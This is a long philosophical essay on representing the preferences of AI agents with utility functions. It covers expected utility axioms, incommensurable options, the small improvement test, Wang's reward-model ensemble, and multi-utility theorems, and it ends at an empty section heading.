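# Specifying a utility function for agents whose preferences may be incommensurable with human preferences

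## Utility functions and four ways preferences can fail to match

A utility function assigns one real number to each outcome, so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected value. Economists use these functions to describe how people choose under risk, and philosophers use them to state how a consistent person ought to choose. Designers of artificial intelligence use them to specify a machine's goals compactly. Given the function and the relevant probabilities, a designer can in principle calculate the right action.

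To specify an artificial agent's preferences with a utility function, someone has to list the possible outcomes and assign a number to each. This may be impossible because of the agent's own preferences, the preferences of the people it is meant to serve, or a problem in bringing the two together. To identify the cause in a given case, we need to know what conditions preferences must meet for such numbers to exist.

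### From preferences to numbers

An agent's preference relation is the set of all pairs of options (A, B) where the agent ranks A at least as high as B, written A ≽ B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

If an agent can rank all of a finite set of options, with ties allowed, giving higher options higher numbers is enough to represent the ranking. But these numbers record only order, so averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two gambles. The first gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and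 5, so the second gamble looks better. Any agent outside a toy problem is sometimes unsure what its actions will lead to, so it needs numbers that represent more than order.

The extra information comes from lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability; pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The prizes may themselves be lotteries. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published an account of which preferences over lotteries amount to maximizing an expected number. It rests on four axioms, which in a common modern form run as follows for any lotteries A, B and C:

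- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: for any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1−p)C for some probability p. Some gamble between the top and the bottom option is exactly as good as the middle one.

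The theorem is that, for a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Here EU, the expected utility of a lottery, is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over its possible outcomes x. A single real violation of any axiom therefore means that no such function represents the agent's preferences.

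Each axiom is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that ends in an outcome it ranks below its starting point. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough risk of death in exchange for $10. Many people reject that trade when they hear it described this way, but accept a similar one when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

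Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais presented in the early 1950s. In one version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people prefer the chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. Subtracting the shared 66% chance of $2,400 from both sides of the first choice shows that it requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). Subtracting the shared 66% chance of nothing from both sides of the second shows that it requires the reverse.

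Human preferences are part of the problem too. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper on machines designed to learn what people value and then act on it, Sotala (2016) cites experimental evidence that humans violate the axioms and so have no consistent utility functions to learn. He considers this far from the most serious problem with the approach.

### What the numbers mean

Suppose the axioms do hold. The numbers then come from a simple procedure, which goes back to a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Imagine an agent that dispatches parcels and cares about three outcomes: the parcel arrives today (the best), the parcel arrives tomorrow (call this M), or the parcel never arrives (the worst). Set u(best) = 1 and u(worst) = 0. Now offer the agent M for certain against a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. At p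 = 0.9 it takes the gamble. At p = 0.5 it takes M. Somewhere in between it switches, and continuity guarantees a point of exact indifference. If that point is p = 0.7, then

u(M) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A fourth or a fortieth outcome between these extremes gets its number in the same way, from its own point of indifference.

The scores of 1 and 0 were arbitrary, though. If we replace u with v = 10u + 3, the best outcome scores 13, the worst 3 and M 10. The gamble that matched M before has an expected score of 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10, so it still matches M. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, the expected value of v is always 10 times the expected value of u, plus 3. So u and v rank all lotteries in the same order.

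Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding any constant would represent the agent's preferences equally well, but no other kind of change would. Squaring the scores, for instance, keeps the three outcomes in order but gives M a score of 0.49 while the matching gamble still scores 0.7, even though the agent is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which measure the same temperatures with different zeros and degree sizes.

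The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, so a score of 0 does not mean "worthless" and a score of 10 does not mean ten of anything. Only the ratios between differences in score are meaningful. For this agent, late delivery is seven tenths of the way up from a lost parcel to prompt delivery, whichever scale is used.

### Describing an agent and building one

The theorem doesn't require an agent to contain a utility function. If the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the function exists as a mathematical description of them, much as a line of best fit describes data. Some decision theorists hold that utility also corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, while others treat it only as a convenient way to represent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that the derived function may not match the agent's actual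 desires and that another formula might fit its psychology better, but they lean towards the realist view as the best explanation of the pattern of preferences.

A designer can use a utility function u to prescribe a machine's choices, by writing it into a program that computes the expected u of each available action and takes the action with the highest result. An observer can also fit a u to the choices of a system built quite differently, in which case the function describes those choices. The two functions can differ even for the same machine. For example, a program with a goal written into it but too little time to search for the best move will make choices that fit some other function, or none.

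A utility function can also be too easy to fit. Suppose a machine swaps A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and each time seems to prefer what it receives. Its preferences appear to violate transitivity, but an analyst can always remove the cycle by relabelling the last outcome "A, having previously held C" and counting it as different from plain A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the worry that, with enough freedom of this sort, expected utility theory excludes nothing. A function that relies on such relabelling may fit everything a system has done so far and still be useless for predicting what it will do next or for building another system like it. Specifying a utility function for an agent therefore requires outcomes that somebody could list in advance.

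An agent may also make choices that no one would want a designer to copy. Sotala describes a test for small children called "Less Is More". A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, points at one, and gets the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so they end up with two. Taken at face value, their choices reveal a preference for fewer treats, but it is hard to believe that any of the children would say they want fewer.

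### Four mismatches

Preferences can fail to match in kind in four ways. Two can occur within a single agent, which may have options it cannot rank or preferences that come in layers. Either one leaves the agent without a utility function. The other two occur between two parties, who may lack a common scale or shared concepts even if each has a utility function of its own.

The first mismatch occurs when one party cannot rank some options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is choosing between a military career and the priesthood. Neither is better for them, and the two are not equally good either, because a slightly higher military salary would not make the military career better (this is the small improvement test). An artificial assistant that plans for this person with a single utility function has to assign a real number to each career. Either two real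 numbers are equal or one is larger, so whatever numbers the designer enters, the assistant will use a ranking that the person does not have.

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to that of von Neumann and Morgenstern but drops the requirement that preferences be complete. A common tool for representing incomplete preferences is a set of utility functions instead of one. The mismatch can also run the other way, with a person who has a firm ranking and a machine that has none. An outside observer can easily miss this. If "prefers" just means "chooses", every agent has complete preferences, because an agent that faces a choice ends up doing something.

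Preferences can also differ in structure. A machine with an absolute rule against killing has lexicographic preferences if it considers everything else, including money, only when its options carry the same risk of a death. The person it works for trades that risk against other goods, for example by driving to the shops. If the machine must choose between the status quo and a gamble that yields either an extra $10 or a death, it prefers the status quo whenever the chance of a death is above zero. If the chance is exactly zero, the gamble is simply $10, and the machine prefers it. No probability makes the machine indifferent, so its preferences violate continuity and no single real-valued function can represent them.

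A designer could approximate the layers with a very large penalty, but not reproduce them exactly. Suppose the status quo scores 0, the extra $10 scores 1 and a death scores minus one billion. The machine would refuse nearly all gambles that risk a death for $10, but it would accept them once the risk fell below about one in a billion, whereas a machine with an absolute rule never would. An absolute rule may not be desirable, however. Very many acts carry *some* chance of killing an innocent person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a strict top layer would decide almost everything and the layers below it would rarely matter.

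Combining two utility functions raises a different difficulty, even when both are well-behaved. Suppose a person and an artificial agent share a budget that can pay for X or Y. The person's function assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y, and the agent's assigns 0 to X and 1 to Y, so the options tie when the functions are added. But assigning 10 to Y instead of 1 would represent the agent's preferences equally well, and Y would then win by ten to one even though neither party's preferences had changed.

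Even when two parties have identical preference rankings, one may hold those preferences more strongly than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically and would accept the same lotteries over them. Cardiff may be a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other, but their choices over lotteries cannot show which person is which. Saying whose preference is stronger requires an interpersonal comparison, which the axioms do not provide. It takes a further rule that fixes each party's scale, known as a normalization, and that rule has to be defended on other grounds. For two humans, the defense can at least appeal to their similar bodies and lives. It is much less clear what it could appeal to for a human and a machine.

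The last mismatch concerns the outcomes themselves. A utility function assigns numbers to a list of outcomes, and the two parties may not divide the world into the same outcomes. Sotala borrows an example from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". The aeroplane raised the question of whether every flight was a trespass on every farm beneath it. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision.

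Suppose a machine learned, before aeroplanes existed, to assign a low utility to "someone enters a landowner's property without permission". Its utility function would favour grounding all aeroplanes, because they fly over private land. People reached a better answer by asking what they had wanted from landownership in the first place, and the utility number does not contain that information. The reverse problem arises when a machine sorts the world into categories of its own. Its utility function may be exact over those categories, but no human can say which of them contain anything worth having.

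Standard utility theory mostly avoids the question of which outcomes to include. The statistician Leonard Savage's version, for example, takes the set of possible outcomes as given before any preferences enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can read that set as everything logically possible, as whatever an outside modeller recognizes, or as whatever the decision-maker recognizes. If the modeller is a human designer and the decision-maker is an artificial agent, the last two sets could be quite different.

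### Why conflict is a different problem

An agent can want very different things from humans without having any of these failures. A well-known thought experiment in AI safety features a machine that wants only paperclips and would turn the rest of the world into them. Its utility function is u(x) = the number of paperclips in x. Any two counts can be compared, so its preferences are complete. They have no cycles or layers, and the machine is indifferent between a certain thousand paperclips and a 50% chance of two thousand. As long as there are finitely many possible counts, its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

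Writing down the utility function is also not the hard part when an opponent's function is a human's multiplied by minus one. The two can agree on the list of outcomes and on which lotteries are equally good, yet disagree about every strict preference. Such an opponent may be far more dangerous than an assistant that cannot rank two careers, but the danger comes from what its utility function contains.

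Even the paperclip machine's utility function is this simple only when the machine is considered alone. A fair compromise with it would require knowing how much one paperclip is worth on a human scale, which again requires a normalization. The one-line function also assumes that the machine's model of the world includes the concept of a paperclip. If the model uses other concepts, a programmer still has to find the ones that correspond to paperclips and decide whether a clip the size of a bridge should count.

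## Options that cannot be ranked

During the Second World War, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying at home to look after his mother. He found neither option better than the other. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2026), Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that better information would not have settled the matter. The student could have known exactly how much he would add to the war effort and how his mother would fare without him, and still have had no preference.

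The small improvement test shows that the two options are not equally good, as it did for the military career and the priesthood. Let A be joining the Free French, B be staying at home, and A+ be a version of A in which the student contributes slightly more to the fight. A+ is better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But the student fully understands the improvement and still does not prefer A+ to B. Since neither A nor B is better and they are not equally good, they are incommensurable.

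No single utility function fits this pattern. To see why, suppose u represents the agent's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred options.

1. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A, so u(A) = u(B).
2. The agent prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A), and therefore u(A+) > u(B).
3. The agent must then prefer A+ to B. It does not, so no such u exists.

The proof does not involve probabilities, so numbers that record only the order of options will fail too. Wlodek Rabinowicz notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that a more complex representation might still work, such as one that gives each option several numbers instead of one.

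The test came from choice theorists and predates most of the philosophy about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

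Whether two options are incommensurable depends on the chooser's preferences, not just on whether the options serve different goals. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. One shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, while another has no preference and still has none if someone adds a grape to one bundle. Even minor choices can involve incommensurable options, as in Wang's example of a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, or in Lisbon, which is cheaper.

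### Five explanations

Philosophers disagree about what explains the pattern. The simplest explanation is that either one option is better or the two are equal, and the student can't tell which. Paul Forrester has defended a view of this kind. It accounts for the test quite well, because someone who has no idea how far apart two options are will learn little about which is better from a slight improvement to one of them.

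Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), replies with a case in which the chooser has little left to learn. You are choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You try both and judge that neither tastes better. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. Chang says that anyone who worries the improvement is too slight to detect can add a second dollop and some cinnamon. This reply is good but incomplete, because the extra cream makes you sure that the new pie beats the old pie, but you could be much less reliable at comparing pie with sorbet.

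Raz accepts the result of the test and holds that the options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison of their overall value holds. The main objection is that this seems to leave no basis for a rational choice. Chang observes that people facing hard choices do sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. Raz answers that a person with good reasons for each of two options is justified in choosing either.

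Chang herself proposes that the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

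Arguments built from many small steps have often failed. For example, removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The philosopher Luke Elson has objected that Chang's argument may rely on the same kind of vagueness, in which case it gives us no reason to add a fourth relation.

John Broome thinks vagueness is the whole explanation. "Better than" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that joining the Free French is better. If the options were incommensurable, it would be plainly false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish vagueness from incommensurability. When the student declines to say that A+ is better than B, he may be judging the claim false, or he may just be unwilling to call it true.

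Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. He relies on the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose A starts out incommensurable with B and we improve it bit by bit. It will eventually become better than B, and we would expect the boundary between the two stages to be vague. On that boundary it is false that B is better and unsettled whether A is. But the principle then makes it true that A is better, so the boundary can't be vague. Broome is more confident that comparisons have vague boundaries than that incommensurability exists, so he gives up incommensurability.

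This argument depends on the collapsing principle, to which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples. Rabinowicz also doubts the argument and constructs a formal model that contains both vagueness and incommensurability. Chang instead objects that if it is merely unsettled which option is better, the student may settle it however he likes, which doesn't seem to capture what was hard about his choice.

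The last explanation appeals to the rankings that a reasonable person could have. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2022), Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz compare options using the set of permissible preference rankings. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If some permissible rankings put A higher and others put B higher, the two are incommensurable. Incommensurability can then come in degrees. If 99 out of 100 permissible rankings put A higher, they call A "almost better" than B. These degrees do not amount to a utility scale, because each option in a series can be almost better than the next while the last is almost better than the first, and real numbers cannot be ordered in such a cycle.

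Johan Gustafsson objects that Chang's argument for a fourth relation between values works just as well for preferences. If her argument succeeds, a single person's preferences also need a fourth relation, and an account built from ordinary preference rankings would omit it.

These explanations have different consequences for a designer. If ignorance is the problem, a correct utility function exists and the designer has to find it, perhaps by giving the machine probabilities over several candidates. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise can yield a utility function, but nothing singles out one as correct. If several rankings are permissible, each can also have a utility function. A machine that used one of these would not be making a mistake, but it would treat as settled a question on which reasonable people may differ.

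If the options are incomparable or on a par, no single utility function can represent them. Assigning equal utilities to options that are on a par fails because parity, unlike equality, isn't transitive. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, but pie with cream is better than plain pie. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this makes parity harder for robots to handle than its rivals. But the same example shows that incomparability isn't transitive either, so a robot built on Raz's view that such options are incomparable would face the same difficulty.

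### Goodman and Chang on machines

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Bryce Goodman applies Chang's theory to machine learning. Machine learning systems train against an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. Goodman argues that options on a par have no such numbers, so machine learning cannot resolve hard choices. He also thinks it is a mistake to try to learn a person's reward function from behaviour, since people facing hard choices don't have one.

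Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must treat men and women fairly. One definition of fairness requires that men and women be equally likely to be recommended. Another requires this only of men and women who are in fact good candidates. He cites a survey that lists more than twenty-one definitions, and a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three natural conditions on fairness are generally incompatible. He concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, so a human has to commit to one. Delegating the choice to AI, he writes, is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

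The proof shows that a designer can't satisfy every definition at once, but this is also true of many easy choices, so it doesn't show that two definitions are on a par. Goodman would need something like the small improvement test for that, and he does not apply it to the definitions.

In the 2024 book chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that a machine should recognize hard choices, stop, and wait for a human rather than flip a coin. She thinks a coin flip is acceptable when options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but not when they are on a par, unless an outside consideration such as saving time justifies it. The human then commits to one option, which in her view creates a new reason to take it. In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, she calls the ability to recognize hard cases "a necessary fix" for alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values.

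Wang agrees that current AI can't identify hard choices but finds the earlier arguments inadequate. Goodman covers only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT, while Chang doesn't specify which systems she means. Neither explains why a machine needs to recognize hard choices, given that people have let ordinary software make decisions for decades without requiring this ability. Wang also objects to defining hard choices in terms of reasons. A self-driving car may reliably choose a slower journey over one with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, but he denies that it does so in response to a reason.

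His remaining objection is that they offer no constructive proposal. This seems unfair to Chang, who proposes stopping to ask a human, though that often won't work because, for example, a car in traffic cannot hand every hard choice to its passenger.

### Wang's argument about optimizers

Wang's own argument starts from how machines pursue several objectives at once. The usual method is to score each option on each objective, multiply the scores by weights, and add them up. The planner in a self-driving car does this with safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims the results reflect a defensible view about who should bear which risks.

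A weighted sum can't represent incommensurability. Suppose, with invented numbers for his holiday example, that Lisbon scores 5 for architecture and 8 for savings, and Barcelona scores 9 and 4. With equal weights the cities tie at 6.5, and with unequal weights they don't tie at all. If a cheaper flight then raises Lisbon's savings score to 8.2, its equally weighted total rises to 6.6 and it wins. Any improvement, however small, breaks a tie between weighted sums in this way, but a person who finds the choice hard would not be swayed by a slightly cheaper flight.

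The other common method uses no weights and keeps every Pareto optimal option, meaning that no alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. These options form the Pareto front. Bertsimas and colleagues used this method on rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. One such rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances, and discarded the rules that were not Pareto optimal. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

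The front helps narrow down the options, but it includes too many to identify the hard choices. Both of the shopper's fruit bundles are on it, whether the shopper is indifferent between them or unable to rank them. It can also contain pairs that anyone could rank. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, having the cake is on the front because it offers more cake. In the holiday example, Barcelona would still be on the front for its architecture even if we raised Lisbon's savings score from 8 to 80.

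A third idea is to measure how undecided the agent seems using policy entropy, which is how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the available actions. A 50/50 split has high entropy and a 10/90 split has low entropy. Wang points out that equal options and uncertainty about which option is better also produce an even split. Repeating the measurement after slightly improving one option may not help much, because many systems choose with some randomness. For them, a slightly better option is only slightly more likely to be chosen, so two options that started out equal would still show a nearly even split.

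Language models complicate the argument because they can discuss a hard choice fluently and describe it as hard. Wang replies that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and has no stake in the seafood or the price. Developers balance objectives such as accuracy and harmlessness when they train the model, but they use a single reward score, so the earlier objection applies. He adds that studies of these models' rationality generally assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they cannot detect a third possibility.

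### Three alignment problems and a jury of reward models

Wang describes three problems this causes, and considers blockage the most important. To align a machine with both efficiency and fairness, a designer has to enter exact weights, but no exact weights are correct. This would be true even if all ethicists agreed, with complete certainty, that a range of weights is acceptable and that nothing favours one point within it. They would then agree that certain choices are hard, but a machine with exact weights would treat those choices as settled. A few theories, such as pure utilitarianism, avoid the problem because they leave no hard choices.

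The untrustworthiness problem is that people may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard. If Sartre's student had felt no difficulty in choosing, we would suspect that something was wrong with him and hesitate to give him responsibility for others. Wang thinks we may feel the same about the machine. This problem seems the weakest of the three, since he also grants that people have been content to rely on software with this limitation.

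A machine that learns from human choices can mistake an arbitrary pick for evidence of what a person values. Someone who picks Lisbon may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking the matter over, and the recorded choice is the same in each case.

His proposed remedy borrows from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. The machine would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and would prefer an option only if every model scored it higher. In the holiday example, one model might give architecture a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.6, with savings taking the rest. The first scores Lisbon 6.8 and Barcelona 6.0, and the second scores them 6.2 and 7.0. The models rank the cities differently, so the machine reports a hard choice. The cheaper flight raises Lisbon's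 scores to 6.92 and 6.28, but the rankings still differ, so the machine passes the small improvement test. The machine would prefer Lisbon only if the city's savings score rose above 10.

One weakness of this calculation is that the choice is hard at 9.9 and clear at 10.1, a sharper boundary than any human traveller has. Someone also has to choose the limits of what is reasonable, here 0.4 and 0.6, which replaces one arbitrary number with two. The two are still easier to defend, because they only have to enclose the acceptable weights. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it. He distinguishes it from robust optimization, which also considers many possible weights but assumes that one set is correct and unknown. Under that assumption, more information could eventually settle the choice of holiday, but Wang thinks there is no single correct set to find.

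### Resolving a hard choice

A machine that recognizes a hard choice can ask a human, pick at random, or try to resolve the choice itself. Wang uses "resolve" only for moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation. A student who tosses a coin to choose between England and home still has no preference afterward. If he instead thinks it through and decides to fight, he has changed what he cares about, and the choice is no longer hard for him.

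Wang holds that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise deny that fully autonomous robots have the power to create reasons, which Chang's theory requires. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but Wang discounts them because humans design the procedure and choose its purpose. This human role doesn't show that the procedure couldn't end in a new preference. Wang himself says that resolving a hard choice takes only an adjustment of objectives within certain bounds, which is far less than complete autonomy.

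Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build an agent that can revise its objectives. It may revise them in a direction its owners dislike, and its decisions would become harder to interpret. People may also want to keep some choices between values for themselves. But sometimes no human will be available and a coin toss will seem inappropriate. Randomizing also weakens the link between the agent's internal state and its action, which matters if we ever want to hold AI agents accountable. Wang acknowledges that most philosophers doubt we can, and he does not reach a verdict.

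### Does the argument reach beyond a single number?

Wang claims that no AI agent designed as an optimizer can identify hard choices. The three-step proof at the start of this section shows that he is right about machines that maximize one number. But a machine can also compare options in pairs without first giving each a total score. It checks whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A. If both are true, the options are equal, and if only one is true, one option is better. If neither is true, the machine cannot rank them.

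Methods of this kind existed well before Wang's paper. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) describe several in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, including a decision procedure named ELECTRE III. In their simplified version, one option counts as at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on two of three criteria and does not trail by 2 or more on any. Take P = (0, 0, 2) and Q = (1, 1, 0). P fails because it leads on only one criterion, and Q fails because it trails by 2 on the third, so the procedure leaves them unranked. Raising Q's first two scores to 1.5 improves Q, but it still trails by 2 on the third criterion, so the pair stays unranked and passes the small improvement test.

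The procedure has faults of its own. Raising Q's first two scores to a thousand would make no difference either, although most people would then prefer Q. Without the rule about trailing, the procedure can also produce cycles, since (2, 0, 1) beats (1, 2, 0), which beats (0, 1, 2), which beats (2, 0, 1), each on two of the three criteria. But it does distinguish equal options from options it cannot rank, which Wang says optimizers can't do.

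He could reply that such a machine isn't an optimizer, but that depends on the definition. Following the economist Amartya Sen, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two standards for justifying a choice. Optimization requires an option at least as good as every alternative, while maximization requires only that no alternative be better. A machine can search for options that meet the weaker standard and report when it finds several it cannot rank. Wang's ensemble does much the same, and every model in it is an ordinary optimizer. His argument therefore counts against weighted sums, and against treating the Pareto front as a complete account of what is hard, but it does not show that optimization itself is to blame.

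Wang also says that choices alone can't clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. This is only partly right, because if two options are equal, a small improvement to one should shift choices toward it, and a large enough sample should show this. Cailloux and Destercke mention two further methods. Deparis and colleagues let people state that they cannot compare two options, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer suggest counting a pair as incomparable when someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, but someone who hopes to learn more before deciding does, so this second method can separate incommensurability from equality but not from uncertainty.

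An engineer could apply all of these tests to a language model that books the holiday itself, whether or not the model has its own preferences about the seafood. Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but he doubts that this would work in practice, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty when labelling training examples. The ensemble's weights and ELECTRE's thresholds depend on the same information. A machine can flag the choices that its designer has told it to treat as hard, but these will be the right ones only if somebody has found out which options people actually cannot rank.

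## Representing preferences without a single utility function

A single utility function cannot record which options a person is unable to rank, so a designer who has this information has to give the machine a different representation. The choice of representation depends on which axiom the preferences violate. A set of utility functions can often represent preferences that violate completeness, and an ordered list of numbers may represent preferences that violate continuity.

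Doubts about completeness are as old as the theorem. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern calling it "very dubious" whether the axiom is an appropriate idealization. Aumann thought all the axioms describe real people badly, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

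Aumann's theory kept a single function that gives x a higher number than y whenever the agent prefers x to y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes this as one-way agreement. A machine that maximizes such a function will never act against the agent's preferences, but identifying which pairs the agent leaves unranked takes more than one function.

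### Requiring every function to agree

Imagine a planner that spends a town's grant on parkland and cycle paths. An option (a, b) provides a hectares of parkland and b kilometres of path. The planner has two utility functions:

u1 = 0.6a + 0.4b

u2 = 0.4a + 0.6b

The planner ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first scores at least as high under both u1 and u2. Let A be (10, 0), all parkland, and B be (0, 10), all paths. A scores 6 under u1 and 4 under u2, while B scores 4 and 6, so the planner has no preference. An eleventh hectare of parkland raises A's scores to 6.6 and 4.4, but B still scores higher under u2. The planner still has no preference, so the pair passes the small improvement test. At 15 hectares, A scores 9 and 6. A now ties with B under u2 and scores higher under u1, so the planner prefers A, as it does for any larger park.

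The number 15 comes from the planner's exchange rates. The planner will give up a kilometre of path for 1.5 hectares or more, and a hectare for 1.5 kilometres or more. If it is offered more than two-thirds of a hectare but less than 1.5 hectares for a kilometre, it has no preference between accepting and refusing. A planner with the single function 0.5a + 0.5b would have one exchange rate, a hectare for a kilometre, and could rank every trade.

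Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out which preferences have this form. For a finite list of outcomes, the conditions on a preference relation ≽ over lotteries are:

- Every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, and the relation is transitive.
- Independence holds, as in the original theorem.
- For any lotteries p, q, r and s, the values of α at which αp + (1−α)q ≽ αr + (1−α)s form a closed set. If the ranking holds at values of α arbitrarily close to some limit, it also holds at the limit.

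A relation meets these conditions if and only if there is a nonempty set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. Completeness is gone, and "every u in U" has replaced the single function.

The continuity condition also had to change. The original version required some gamble between the top and bottom options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Consider a gamble that yields (10, 10) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. It scores 10p under both functions, while A scores 6 under one and 4 under the other, so no value of p makes the gamble exactly as good as A under both. The planner prefers A when p is below 0.4, prefers the gamble when p is above 0.6, and has no preference in between. Ramsey's procedure for measuring utility therefore returns an interval instead of a point.

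The theorem has a geometric explanation. Independence means that only the difference between two lotteries matters, so we can collect all the differences the agent would accept. If it accepts two changes, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either, so the acceptable changes form a cone. For the planner, this cone is a wedge in the plane, with one edge along "lose 2 hectares, gain 3 kilometres" and the other along "gain 3 hectares, lose 2 kilometres". An agent with a single utility function accepts everything on one side of a straight line. The wedge is the overlap of two such half-planes, one for u1 and one for u2. Completeness would widen the wedge to a full half-plane, so one function would be enough. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) treats the cone itself as the agent's utility and the functions as ways to measure it.

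With infinitely many outcomes, the result holds only in some cases. Dubra and colleagues proved it for outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars, using a continuity condition suited to that space. They left open whether it also holds for an arbitrary set of outcomes when every lottery has finitely many prizes. Leonetti (2022) shows in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that it does if the set is countable, but that for every uncountable set some preference relation meets the conditions and has no representation. McCarthy and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion and add an axiom that restores the result in many uncountable cases. A designer with a finite list of outcomes doesn't face these limits and can check a proposed preference with linear programming.

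### How much of the set is fixed

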